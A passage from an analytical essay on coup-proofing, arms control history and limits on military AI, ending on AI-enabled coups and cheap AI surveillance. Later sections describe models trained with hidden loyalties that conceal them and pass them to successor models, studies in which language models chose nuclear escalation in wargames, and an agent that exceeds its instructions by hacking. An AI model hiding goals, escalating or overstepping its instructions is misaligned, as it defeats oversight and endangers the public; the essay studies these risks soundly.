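If this is right, the 8 per cent risk in the invented example should fall when war becomes very likely, which strengthens the case for a strong army in the countries that need one most. The risk should rise again when the enemy goes away. The Continental Army, for example, was most threatening at Newburgh, when its war was nearly won.

### How coup-proofed armies fight

Rulers who fear their armies rarely rely on pay alone. James Quinlivan's article *Coup-Proofing* (1999) described how the rulers of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia put relatives and members of trusted religious or ethnic groups in sensitive commands. They also built a second army to balance the regular one, and set up several security agencies that spied on the officers and on each other. The Song emperors' division of command was an early version of the same idea.

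These methods might lose battles. An officer appointed because of family ties may not know how to use tanks. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, points out that rival forces take resources away from the regular army and make it harder for units to coordinate. Plotters need coordination to stage a coup, but an army also needs it to attack with infantry, tanks and aircraft together.

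In a statistical study, *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (2011), Pilster and Böhmelt found that the more a state had coup-proofed relative to its enemy, the worse it did on the battlefield. They measured coup-proofing mainly by how far a state had divided its ground forces into rival organisations. Vipin Narang and Caitlin Talmadge used new data on wars between states in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* (2018), and found that countries with coup-proofed or otherwise troubled civil-military relations were more likely to lose those wars.

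We cannot tell from these results whether coup-proofing raises the share of wars an army loses from 10 per cent to 12 or to 30. The size of the effect depends on how strong the enemy is and how severe the measures are. States that coup-proof heavily also tend to have other problems, such as poverty and ethnic division, which a statistical study can only partly control for.

The best way around this is to compare the same army before and after its ruler changes the rules. Talmadge's book *The Dictator's Army* (2015) does this for Iraq. When Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980, he had chosen many commanders for their political reliability, training was poor, and officers needed permission from Baghdad for decisions they should have made themselves. The slow advance gave Iran time to recover. In February 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula, Iraq's main outlet to the Gulf, and Saddam began to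 give capable officers more freedom and let them train large units realistically. In April 1988 Iraq retook the peninsula in less than two days. The Republican Guard, which had begun as Saddam's protection against his own army, played a leading part in the attack.

Iraq had the same dictator, the same enemy and much the same population throughout, so none of these can explain the improvement. But by 1988 Iran was exhausted and badly outnumbered, and Iraq was using nerve gas on a large scale with the help of American intelligence. With these advantages, even a mediocre army might have won the battle, though probably not so quickly.

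Talmadge also compares North and South Vietnam. South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, had survived a coup attempt in 1960 and promoted officers he trusted. At Ap Bac in January 1963, his troops failed to destroy about 350 guerrillas, despite outnumbering them several times over and having helicopters and armoured vehicles. Coup-proofing had weakened his army in battle, and it didn't prevent his generals from overthrowing and killing him ten months later. In North Vietnam, the Communist Party controlled the army closely but didn't fear a coup from it, so it could promote officers who won and let them train properly.

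North Vietnamese soldiers may also have fought better because they believed in their cause, but the comparison still suggests that firm political control doesn't have to ruin an army. The damage comes from particular methods of control, and a ruler who feels safe can do without most of them.

McMahon and Slantchev doubt that rulers deliberately choose loyal but incompetent generals. They argue that a bad general wastes whatever the ruler gives him, so a ruler who fears a coup does better to appoint a good general and give him fewer troops. They traced the 27 men, besides Saddam, who held Iraq's top commands in 1987 and 1988. Of these, 11 kept their posts after the war, 8 were promoted, 2 retired and 2 died. The fate of the other 4 is unknown. If Saddam had tolerated competent generals only while Iran threatened him, he should have removed most of them when the war ended in 1988.

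But the study follows them only until 1990 or 1991, and Iraq needed its generals again once it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. One of the dead was presumably the defence minister, Adnan Khairallah. His helicopter crashed in 1989, and many people suspected Saddam of murdering him. The figures fit McMahon and Slantchev's view, but the interval between the wars was too short to establish whether it is right.

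Coup-proofing can also endanger other countries. Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016) argue in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* that rulers who have weakened their armies by coup-proofing try to compensate with alliances or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Saddam's gas attacks are consistent with that. Such substitutes also make it harder to measure how much coup-proofing weakens an army, because a state that wins with gas or a powerful ally may still have a weak army.

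### Whether coup-proofing stops coups

Poor performance in battle might be acceptable if coup-proofing worked. Coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who keep presidential guards, militarised police or similar forces outside military command, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*. The page introduces a 2020 book by political scientist Erica De Bruin, who assembled data on the security forces of 110 countries. Rival forces make coordination harder for plotters and have their own reasons to resist a coup.

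Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, studied countries worldwide from 1961 to 2000 and found that rival forces also deter coup attempts. But Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, mention another study that found no effect on either attempts or outcomes.

Powell also found that better-funded armies attempt fewer coups. This counts against the invented example, in which the stronger army is eight times as likely to seize power. McMahon and Slantchev reply that military budgets combine salaries with weapons. Higher pay gives soldiers less reason to rebel, while better weapons make them more able to, and a study of total spending cannot separate these effects. The objection is sound, but it also means the statistics don't support the example's figure of 8 per cent. Nobody has shown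 that a stronger army is generally more likely to stage a coup.

Creating a rival force can also provoke the army it is meant to restrain. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) argues that, because of this risk of retaliation, dictators have to choose carefully when to create one. If rulers create rival forces mainly when the army is unable to retaliate, studies of whether these forces work will overestimate their effectiveness.

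Another danger is that officers who can't seize the capital will start a war outside it. In *Leader Survival Strategies*, Powell (2017) examined authoritarian regimes between 1971 and 2011 and found that heavily coup-proofed ones were considerably more likely to have a civil war when the risk of a coup was high, but no more likely when it was low. Powell's explanation is that a nervous ruler keeps his best units at home to guard him instead of sending them against rebels. In Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping*, the political scientist Theodore McLauchlin adds that rulers who keep power to themselves are especially likely to face rebellions by part of the army.

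Some regimes manage without much coup-proofing. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that governments founded by victorious rebels last unusually long because their leaders share power with the commanders who fought beside them. Years of depending on each other make their promises believable, while governments in the formal models often can't make believable promises. This kind of trust is hard to copy, however, because it takes a long war to produce.

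*Capital gains* (2026) looks at differences within a single army. It examines how government troops become less effective farther from the capital, and argues that rival forces change the size of this effect. If so, a national average could hide large differences between the units guarding the president and those at the border.

### How much of this applies to rules on AI

The studies of coup-proofing mostly concern rulers who promote for loyalty, split their commands or restrict training because they fear their own officers. They don't test whether a yearly vote on the army, a ban on policing citizens or a court's power to stop a deployment loses wars. They also contain little on ceilings on an army's size, so they don't cover Poland's limit of 24,000 men. Democracies have a good record in war, and *Do Democracies Engage Less in Coup-Proofing* (Pilster and Böhmelt, 2012) considers whether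 this is partly because they have less need to coup-proof. Even if it is, that would show only that democracies avoid a more damaging kind of control, not that their legal limits do no harm in war.

Saddam's army therefore doesn't show that the Pentagon will lose wars if a supplier forbids mass surveillance, but the reasons coup-proofing does harm can still help in judging particular rules. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) attribute the harm to the loss of leadership, initiative and coordination between units. Some rules on AI could have the same effects. Suppose a government feared that one general might control all its military AI, and gave each service a separate system that couldn't share data with the others. This would make it harder for plotters to act together, but also for pilots and the troops they were supporting. Choosing a model because its maker supports the president would resemble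 promoting a general for the same reason. And soldiers who were allowed to use an AI system in war but not in exercises would be badly prepared, as Iraq's army was in 1980.

A ban on using AI to watch citizens at home does none of this. It leaves commanders free to train with the system and use it against an enemy. The ban could still weaken an army in battle if engineers build it in clumsily and the model refuses to analyse intercepted enemy messages because they look like private correspondence. Testing can measure how often that happens, though no comparable test exists for the 8 per cent.

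Rules that require human approval are harder to judge, because how much they hinder an army depends on who approves and how quickly. Iraqi officers lost opportunities early in the war while they waited for Baghdad. An officer beside the operator can approve a strike much faster than a distant headquarters or a supplier that wants to review each new mission. Coded locks suit nuclear weapons, but an air defence crew with thirty seconds to stop a missile cannot wait for a code from headquarters.

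## Can limits hold when rivals may ignore them?

A country that limits its own armed forces cannot make its enemies do the same. Madison raised this point about armies, and people now raise it about military AI. If American commanders must wait for a person to approve each strike and Chinese commanders do not have to, the Americans may lose the battle without their rule having protected anyone.

The objection that rivals may ignore limits applies only to limits that make a force weaker in war. China gains nothing when a law stops the US Army from spying on Americans. For limits that do weaken a force, the usual reply is that rivals can accept them together through arms control, meaning shared limits on capability or use, usually set by treaty. If two equal navies each scrap half their ships, they stay equal and both save money. Yet Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*,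 note that states have mostly armed without any agreed limits, and that in 2016 the world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on its militaries.

Governments also sign treaties to gain an advantage, a motive that *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists alongside disarmament and stability. A country that is ahead may want a treaty that preserves its lead, which gives its rivals a reason to refuse.

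### Gas and balloons, 1899

In 1899, delegates from 26 countries met at The Hague at the invitation of Tsar Nicholas II, who was worried about the cost of matching Austria's new artillery. One of their declarations banned dropping explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years. Another banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Both applied only in wars between countries that had accepted them, and neither provided a way to check compliance.

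In 1899 an American delegate, William Crozier, proposed limiting the balloon ban to five years. Nobody could aim a bomb from a balloon then, so he thought such bombs would kill bystanders without affecting the battle. But he thought better aircraft might one day shorten a war. Countries accepted the ban while they gave up nothing by doing so. When it came up for renewal in 1907, airships were improving, and Germany, France and Russia declined to sign. German air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War.

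The ban on gas shells had no end date, and all the main European powers had accepted it by 1907. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the Allied trenches. Germany's defenders argued that a cylinder was not a projectile. Britain replied with chlorine five months later, and by the end of the war gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers.

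The 1899 Hague declaration against asphyxiating gases failed when Germany released chlorine at Ypres in 1915, but the countries that had kept to it did not lose the war as a result. The chlorine opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line, but Germany had too few reserves nearby to exploit it. The Allies then caught up quickly because chlorine was a common industrial chemical. A country that waits for its rival to break a limit runs a bigger risk when the weapon takes years to develop.

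### The Washington Naval Treaty

The naval treaty of 1922 let Britain and the United States keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each. Japan could have 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship of this kind could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches, and the five countries largely stopped building them for ten years. In return for Japan's lower total, Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

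The treaty had no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that espionage was enough to check its limits on the largest ships. Britain opposed the inspections that a broader treaty would have required because it feared that inspectors would discover weaknesses in its forces. France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany was staying weaker.

Smaller violations were harder to see. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs, and the British worked out that she was well over the 10,000 tons the treaty allowed. Navies also competed within the rules. The treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built many more, until Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on totals in 1930.

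Japan ended the treaty openly, giving the required two years' notice in December 1934. In 1937 it began building the battleship *Yamato*, which displaced over 60,000 tons. Its navy had come to see the lower ratio as a humiliation. Katō Tomosaburō, the minister who negotiated the ratio, had thought it favoured Japan, because the United States could have built far more ships without limits.

Congress did not authorise a fleet as large as the treaty allowed until 1934, which weakens the critics' claim that the treaty left the United States unprepared. The treaty may have encouraged Congress to relax, but the Depression and a public that wanted no more wars explain the delay at least as well.

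### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans developing, making or keeping germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought germ weapons were slow and unpredictable, and added little for a country with nuclear bombs. The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, secretly expanded its own programme in the early 1970s. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax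 spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, after a defector had described it to the British.

This example best supports people who distrust arms control. NIPP (2026), an occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and so keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of a breach, but it stayed in the convention and did not rebuild its arsenal.

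The United States suffered no obvious loss from this. The Soviet Union never used the weapons against it, and American nuclear weapons were a strong reason not to. A party that keeps to a limit can tolerate a rival's cheating if it has another way to deter an attack. That would be less reassuring if the technology might decide an ordinary battle.

Governments later spent six years negotiating inspections for the convention. In 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat but might expose American biodefence work and the trade secrets of drug companies.

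### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Unlike the ban on biological weapons, the ban on chemical weapons that took effect in 1997 has checks on compliance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts it as one of only two major non-nuclear agreements since 1945 with verification requirements. Its 193 parties may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, and those that had stocks had to destroy them. Inspectors visit civilian chemical factories as well as military sites. A party can also demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, though none ever has. The inspected country may cover unrelated equipment during such an inspection.

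Inspectors have confirmed that the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention destroyed all the chemical weapons they declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed its last declared weapons in July 2023.

Some parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have cheated. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later found that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. Britain blames Russia, also a party, for poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018.

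The convention has probably lasted partly because gas works poorly against a modern army with masks and protective suits. Iraq found it useful against Iran in the 1980s, and Syria used it on people who had little protection and could not retaliate in kind. A treaty that relies on fear of retaliation protects such victims least.

### Why some limits last

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that no outside authority can force a state to obey an arms control treaty, so states generally rely on reciprocity. Reciprocity works best when the forbidden weapon has little military value, everyone can tell what is forbidden, the parties can check on each other, and few countries need to agree.

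The four agreements support these conditions unevenly. Military value explains a good deal, since countries kept the balloon ban while bombing from the air was useless and dropped it as aircraft improved. Clear wording also helps. A rule against gas in projectiles left Germany free to use cylinders, while the modern ban covers chemical weapons regardless of how they are delivered. The evidence that having few parties helps is weakest. The naval treaty had five parties and collapsed when one left, while the chemical convention has survived violations by some of its 193 parties.

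Checking is harder than it looks, and Coe and Vaynman have a formal model of why. One state may arm in secret, and another watches for it. Suppose an attempt to arm costs *k*, succeeds with probability *λ* and brings a gain of *G* if it does. Everyone learns of a success, and the watching state detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability *τ*. The agreement saves the two sides a total of *S* by avoiding an arms race or a war. The watching state can offer up to that amount as a reward for compliance and withdraw it on discovering cheating. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, an agreement can hold when

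[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

With the invented values *λ* = 0.2, *G* = 50, *k* = 2 and *S* = 20, cheating is worth 8. If the watching state relies on spies who detect one unsuccessful attempt in ten, a rival that cheats can expect to lose only 5.6, so it cheats. Inspectors who detect half of the unsuccessful attempts would raise the expected loss to 12, and the agreement would hold.

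But inspectors may learn where the other side's air defences are weak. The watching state could then gain more by attacking, so it will honour the agreement only if it keeps more of the savings. If that leaves 10 to offer as a reward, the expected loss from cheating falls to 6, and the agreement fails again. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare", Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to verify compliance can also reveal enough to threaten a state's security. They argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections, although he had nothing to hide, because he thought the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. They also find this trade-off in nearly every Cold War negotiation they examined. It explains why states refuse treaties better than why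 they leave them. Japan left the interwar naval treaties even though its rivals could count its battleships.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) apply similar reasoning to technology with both civilian and military uses. Nearly all technology has both, so they ask how easily an inspector can tell military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a fermenter for vaccines looks much like one for anthrax, so inspectors must look more closely. The more widely a country uses the technology, the more unrelated secrets these inspections will expose.

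### How AI fares

AI does badly on most of the conditions that help limits hold. Governments believe it has high military value, and that belief is enough to make them refuse a ban even if it is wrong.

It is also unclear what counts as an autonomous weapon. The United States uses roughly the usual definition, but *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) quotes critics who think it might also cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. A treaty based on the much narrower definition China has proposed to the UN would ban almost nothing that anyone is building, because an unacceptable weapon must, among other things, be impossible to stop and able to expand its own abilities beyond human expectations.

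Verification is the hardest condition to meet. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable measurement reveals what an AI model will do. A software update may also turn a drone that waits for human approval into an autonomous weapon. Even after an attack, public information does not always establish how far humans were involved (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). An inspector who could examine the software would learn a great deal about how the drone fights, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

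The number of countries that need to agree depends on the system. Only a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, can build the most capable models, but dozens of countries can put simple targeting software on a cheap drone.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of CNAS concluded that a ban on all military AI is unlikely to succeed, but narrower limits might. They suggested limiting things outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's physical features or the computer chips that AI needs.

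| Limit | Would armies give up little? | Is the line clear? | Can rivals check it safely? | Would few parties be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI may decide to launch nuclear weapons | Probably | Mostly | No | Yes, nine |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | No | Partly | No | No |
| No AI may recommend targets to officers | No | No | No | No |
| A ceiling on the computing power used to train a model | No | Yes, if it is a number | Partly, since large data centres are visible | Yes, for now |

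States have gone furthest in limiting AI's role in nuclear decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can check the promise, but like the balloon ban of 1899, it rules out something few leaders would want to do anyway.

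### The case for speed

If rivals cannot verify each other's compliance with a limit, a country that adopts it has to assume it may be the only one complying. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth expected a race in military AI "for the foreseeable future" and concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

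Hegseth did not define "alignment." AI researchers use the word to mean that a system does what people intend, but managers also use it to mean agreement between offices. The sentence appears in a passage about adoption rates and cycle times, so he may have meant either.

Hegseth's orders called for the newest AI models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. A "Barrier Removal Board" would meet every month and could waive any requirement not set by statute. He listed testing and certification, as well as hiring and contracts, among the areas where barriers should be removed. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". One of seven priority projects would develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

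Hegseth also ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. The order led to the dispute with Anthropic.

The memorandum gives few reasons for its claim that speed wins, so its defenders have to supply most of them. Armies learn to use a technology by using it. In 1940 France had more tanks than Germany, some of them better, but German crews had practised fighting together with radios and aircraft. A force that waits for reliable AI may get the same software a year after its enemy and have officers who have never worked with it.

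Delay also kills people, though no inquiry will identify them. If AI has sped up threat warnings to pilots as much as one American general claims, each extra month of testing would have left pilots relying on slower warnings. Defending against a large drone attack may leave no time for human decisions. An enemy that sees a capable force may also decide not to attack, so fielding AI early could prevent a war.

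*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, thinks the department has historically used too little AI. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," he said in a statement quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. On this view, the United States has been running the risks of delay for years without accounting for them.

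### What is known about China

How much harm a delay would do depends on how close the competition is. The memorandum refers to adversaries without naming China, but China is the only country close to the United States in frontier AI.

Public evidence about China's military AI is thin and mostly old. In 2021, Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 AI contracts that Chinese military buyers published in 2020. They estimated that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about as much as the US military. In a survey of public information up to 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list three Chinese systems: a language model for commanders, an aircraft that carries a swarm of drones, and an uncrewed patrol ship. They class all three as demonstrated but not yet deployed, while several American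 systems, including Maven, were already in use.

Chinese officers also have doubts about military AI. In 2024 Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, reviewed 64 Chinese articles on the subject and found that experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust the systems. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little recent combat data. In his memorandum, Hegseth counts two decades of such data as an American advantage that no other military can copy.

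Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. This is a reason for the United States to keep working on military AI, but a weaker reason to skip tests that take a few weeks.

Secrecy makes it easy to overestimate a rival. In 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but satellites soon showed that it had only a handful. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think uncertainty about AI weapons is having a similar effect, because governments that cannot tell how useful the weapons will be would rather overinvest than fall behind. Secrecy can also lead to underestimates, as it did with the Soviet germ weapons programme, whose size few outsiders guessed.

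### When haste makes a force weaker

A military with an unreliable weapon can lose battles it would have won had it developed the weapon more slowly. The US Navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo it had hardly ever fired with a live warhead. The torpedo ran too deep, and it often exploded early or not at all. Submarine crews risked their lives firing duds at Japanese ships until the Navy fixed the last major fault in late 1943. Thrift and secrecy, rather than haste, had prevented proper tests, but skipping tests to save time could have the same result.

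AI is especially prone to this sort of failure. Its performance can drop sharply in conditions unlike those in its training or testing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Commanders who trust the system may not notice the error until they have hit the wrong target.

The other danger is that AI makes a crisis worse. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time, from a list that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation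 replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, and in two of those an accident escalated GPT-5.2's move beyond what it had chosen. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing.

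GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games, but in all of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. If it explains even part, that counts against the case for speed, since commanders will most want AI when time is short.

Jensen and colleagues used a very different design. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that also develops AI for the US military. They tested eight models with multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios written by experts. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of 380,560 answers.

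In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The two studies are less contradictory than they look, because a game gives a model many chances to use a weapon. A model with a 2 per cent chance of doing so each turn would do it at least once in about 28 per cent of sixteen-turn games, roughly the average length in Payne's study. That is still well below 64 per cent. The rest of the gap may come from playing against an opponent that also escalates, or from a game in which one side always wins. Neither study compared the models with people in the same situations, so they don't show whether a human leader would have been more careful.

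The instability that Jensen and colleagues found is more directly relevant to an army. When a model was given the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers matched only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once will not know that the model might give different advice if asked again. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

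These results show that a model needs testing before anyone relies on its advice in a crisis, but not that armies should keep AI out of logistics or translation. The tests have to be repeated for each new version, because Jensen and colleagues' findings hold only for the versions they tested. This conflicts less with Hegseth's 30 days than it seems to, since their test needed about 48,000 answers from each model, which a computer can collect quickly. Finding out how officers use the advice takes longer, and a board with the power to waive testing requirements may decide not to wait.

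### Where the talks stand in late 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under a 1980 UN convention on certain conventional weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules at a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that Russia also dragged out the negotiations. It lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, although Ukraine is at war and uses large numbers of drones.

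UN talks on autonomous weapons ran past their deadline and ended in a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. Those states could write a treaty outside these talks without the countries that object, as others did with landmines in 1997, but it would not bind the armies they most want to restrain.

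The declarations from a separate series of summits on responsible military AI are much less demanding, since they are voluntary. The United States and China both endorsed the first declaration, at The Hague in 2023. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles on matters such as human responsibility and testing, and the United States and China did not.

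Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government calling it "AI".

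In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US-China dialogue on AI now existed and the two sides were setting up the channel. He also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). None of this limits what either military may build or use.

The channel could still prevent a misunderstanding, for instance if an AI agent exceeded its instructions and broke into the other country's computers. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. But a government can only warn the other side about an incident it knows about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents,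 and then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on.

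## What is lost when machines replace soldiers and analysts?

Armies have always been made up of people, who sometimes refuse orders. James II's officers deserted him in 1688, and in 2020 General Milley would not use troops against protesters when President Trump asked. Soldiers may refuse because they have relatives in the crowd or fear prison, reasons an AI system does not have. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and intelligence analysts, a ruler who wants to misuse an army may no longer need the consent of anyone likely to refuse.

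Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that this could let a handful of people, or even one person, take over an established democracy. Their argument has four steps:

1. Even dictators need many people to cooperate, because soldiers, civil servants and workers each hold a little of the power to get things done.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do those people's jobs.
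3. Developers can build loyalty to one person into an AI system, either openly or in secret.
4. A few people who control such systems could therefore seize power without winning over anyone else.

The second step is a forecast. In April 2025 Davidson and his co-authors described future AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No army has replaced its infantry with such robots, but a plotter would not need a fully automated army. Their report notes that 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey in 1967 and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981, and that both groups succeeded because others did not stop them.

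Open loyalty is the more plausible half of the third step. A head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces, so a demand that military AI obey the head of state sounds proper. Davidson and colleagues imagine a system whose developers train it to follow both the law and the president without deciding which comes first. People might not notice this omission in peacetime, and a war scare would give officials a reason to deploy the system before anyone had fixed the problem.

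Secret loyalty takes more steps. The head of an AI company could tell the company's AI engineers to give the next model a hidden loyalty to him. That model would help hide the same loyalty in its successor, and each successor would do the same until the army bought one. Researchers have trained models to conceal a goal as a demonstration, but Davidson and colleagues describe this kind of deception as still basic and easy to discover. Whether that remains true depends on how good auditors' tools are and whether companies let auditors see the training data. Buying from several companies also helps, since one company's models can monitor another's. The Pentagon has several suppliers, but it has spent much of 2026 removing one of them.

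In a March 2026 essay on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument that doesn't depend on anyone plotting. He expects AI systems to make up nearly the whole workforce of armies, governments and companies within about twenty years. If he is right, whoever decides what those systems will refuse to do will matter more to the public's safety than any general does now.

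### Watching people used to take people

In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and well over 100,000 informers to watch a population of about 16 million. People had to open the letters, listen to the tapes and write the reports. The United States would need nearly two million full-time staff today to match the Stasi's ratio of full-time staff to population. The US Army's domestic spying in the 1960s was on a far smaller scale.

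Patel estimated the cost of using AI instead of people to monitor surveillance cameras in the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras, one image from each every ten seconds, and about 1,000 tokens per image (tokens are the units in which a model processes text and pictures). At ten cents per million tokens, that comes to a little over $30 billion a year, and he expected the price to keep falling quickly. The same job would take 42 million people, about a quarter of the American labour force, if each watched ten screens for forty hours a week.

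The estimate covers only watching the footage. Shops and households own most of the cameras, so a government would first have to get the footage from them. That may not be difficult, since telegraph companies once handed private messages to the NSA. The model would also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one American in a thousand, police officers would have to check about 340,000 false suspects. That would be a serious problem for a government trying to solve crimes, but it might not be for one trying to frighten its opponents.

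Some of this surveillance might be legal. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often have powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI, a leader could enforce every tax rule and building code against opponents and leave friends alone. The shortage of staff had worked as a use limit that legislators never had to write down or defend.

### Ten commanders or two

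Suppose a president needs ten commanders to carry out an illegal order, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance (an invented figure) of agreeing. The chance that all ten agree is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. If AI lets the president replace eight of them, the chance that the remaining two both agree is 64 per cent.

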